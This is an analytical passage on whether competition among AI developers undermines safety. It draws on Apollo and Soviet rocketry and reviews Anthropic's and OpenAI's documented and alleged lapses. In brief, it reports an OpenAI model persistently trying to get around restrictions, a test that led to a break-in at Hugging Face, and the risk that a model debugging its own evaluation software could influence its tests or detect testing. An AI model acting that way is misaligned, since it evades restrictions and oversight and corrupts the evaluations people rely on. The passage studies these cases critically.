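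There is some evidence that rivals and governments copy Anthropic. It was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, and GovAI counts 11 others that have since adopted similar ones. The pseudonymous critic CA23 also thinks, in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But a company can publish a framework without giving up much. It would be stronger evidence if a rival copied a safeguard that reduced its own sales or delayed one of its models.

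People can also influence the debate by leaving. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. But people probably listened to Coxon partly because he had worked at leading companies.

Staying at the frontier may help a developer's safety researchers find dangers that weaker models don't have. Abiri doubts this, because researchers with full access to the best models still can't reliably correct deception and similar faults. Access doesn't guarantee a solution to these harder problems, but it did help OpenAI find another one. The company discovered how persistently its long-running model would try to get around restrictions only when staff began using it.

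The premise about having enough of a lead is the most doubtful. Amodei says Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by keeping Mythos-class models from general release until June 2026. If so, it gave up something valuable for safety. But CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month to spare when it most needs to slow down. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore favors pausing AI research and seeking an international agreement. If China refused, he would want the United States to go as slowly as it could without losing.

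A lead does not guarantee caution. Rickover was ahead of his rival when he delayed Nautilus for repairs, but the Searcy fire happened when the United States was far ahead in missiles. An AI developer's conduct while it leads is therefore better evidence of its caution than its reasons for wanting a lead.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how the argument can justify one compromise after another. Zarkesh, who led an infrastructure team at Anthropic, writes that employees who believe the company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable.

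Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause fits this account, while the Mythos delay and the November pause in releases count against it. Amodei also changed his mind in 2026, concluding that investing in safety was no longer enough and that AI's abilities had to improve more slowly.

Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. Outsiders could check this more easily if the company named in advance the test results that would make it stop. The case for staying in front would be stronger if Anthropic chose further delays while a rival was close, without an incident forcing them, and weaker if it kept loosening its rules whenever its lead shrank.

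### Apollo as a model for testing AI

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, an online essay, presents NASA's Moon program as proof that strict safety can survive a race. It describes a series of missions that each had to succeed before the next could go ahead, and proposes similar stages for AI, with an independent body able to stop progress. Outside testers would get at least 60 business days with a frontier model, or twelve weeks, which is longer than the period in which OpenAI had its five launches.

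The essay is right that Apollo 8 depended on the success of Apollo 7 and that NASA made major changes after the fire. But its claim that "no step was skipped" is wrong, because all-up testing replaced the planned stage-by-stage flights of the Saturn V. The change to Apollo 8's mission also contradicts the essay's claim that NASA never redefined a milestone to suit the schedule.

The essay also claims that the Soviets never paused, but they stopped flying crews after Soyuz 1 and kept them off Zond. Both countries could be cautious and could take shortcuts, so the contrast between them does not prove that safety won the race.

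Passing a series of stages would also provide less assurance for AI than it did for Apollo, because NASA knew what a successful landing required and did not have to consider whether a rocket could tell it was being tested.

The essay's best evidence comes from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. Under time pressure, staff had used the model to debug the software for evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own tests. The essay sensibly proposes that a separate team check this software. But time pressure alone does not show that a rival caused the shortcut.

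### Which old failures have appeared in AI?

Several failures from the older programs have counterparts at AI companies. In the table, "documented" means a company's own account or records support the claim, and "alleged" means the claim rests mainly on accusations. "Absent" means there is no confirmed public case, although a company could be keeping one secret.

| Historical mechanism | AI evidence | Status | Was a rival the cause? |
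|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping tests | Anthropic produced training environments faster than it could vet them | Documented | Unknown; Anthropic does not explain the hurry |
| Open items at approval | OpenAI released newer models without fine-tuning tests it had promised | Documented | Alleged by insiders |
| Hazard not recognized | OpenAI ran the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in without adequate monitoring | Documented | OpenAI's account mentions no rival |
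| Senior presence overriding rules | No confirmed case like Nedelin's at the R-16 launch pad | Absent | Does not apply |
| Unanswered dissent | OpenAI's leaders missed the importance of a team's warning signs | Documented | No direct evidence |
| Retaliation for dissent | OpenAI fired a safety executive after she raised objections | Alleged; OpenAI denies a link | No direct evidence |

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have less need to break safety rules than Nedelin did, because the rules already give them the final decision. The evidence that the lapses in the table occurred is much stronger than the evidence that a race caused them. None of these lapses is as clearly linked to competition as Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.
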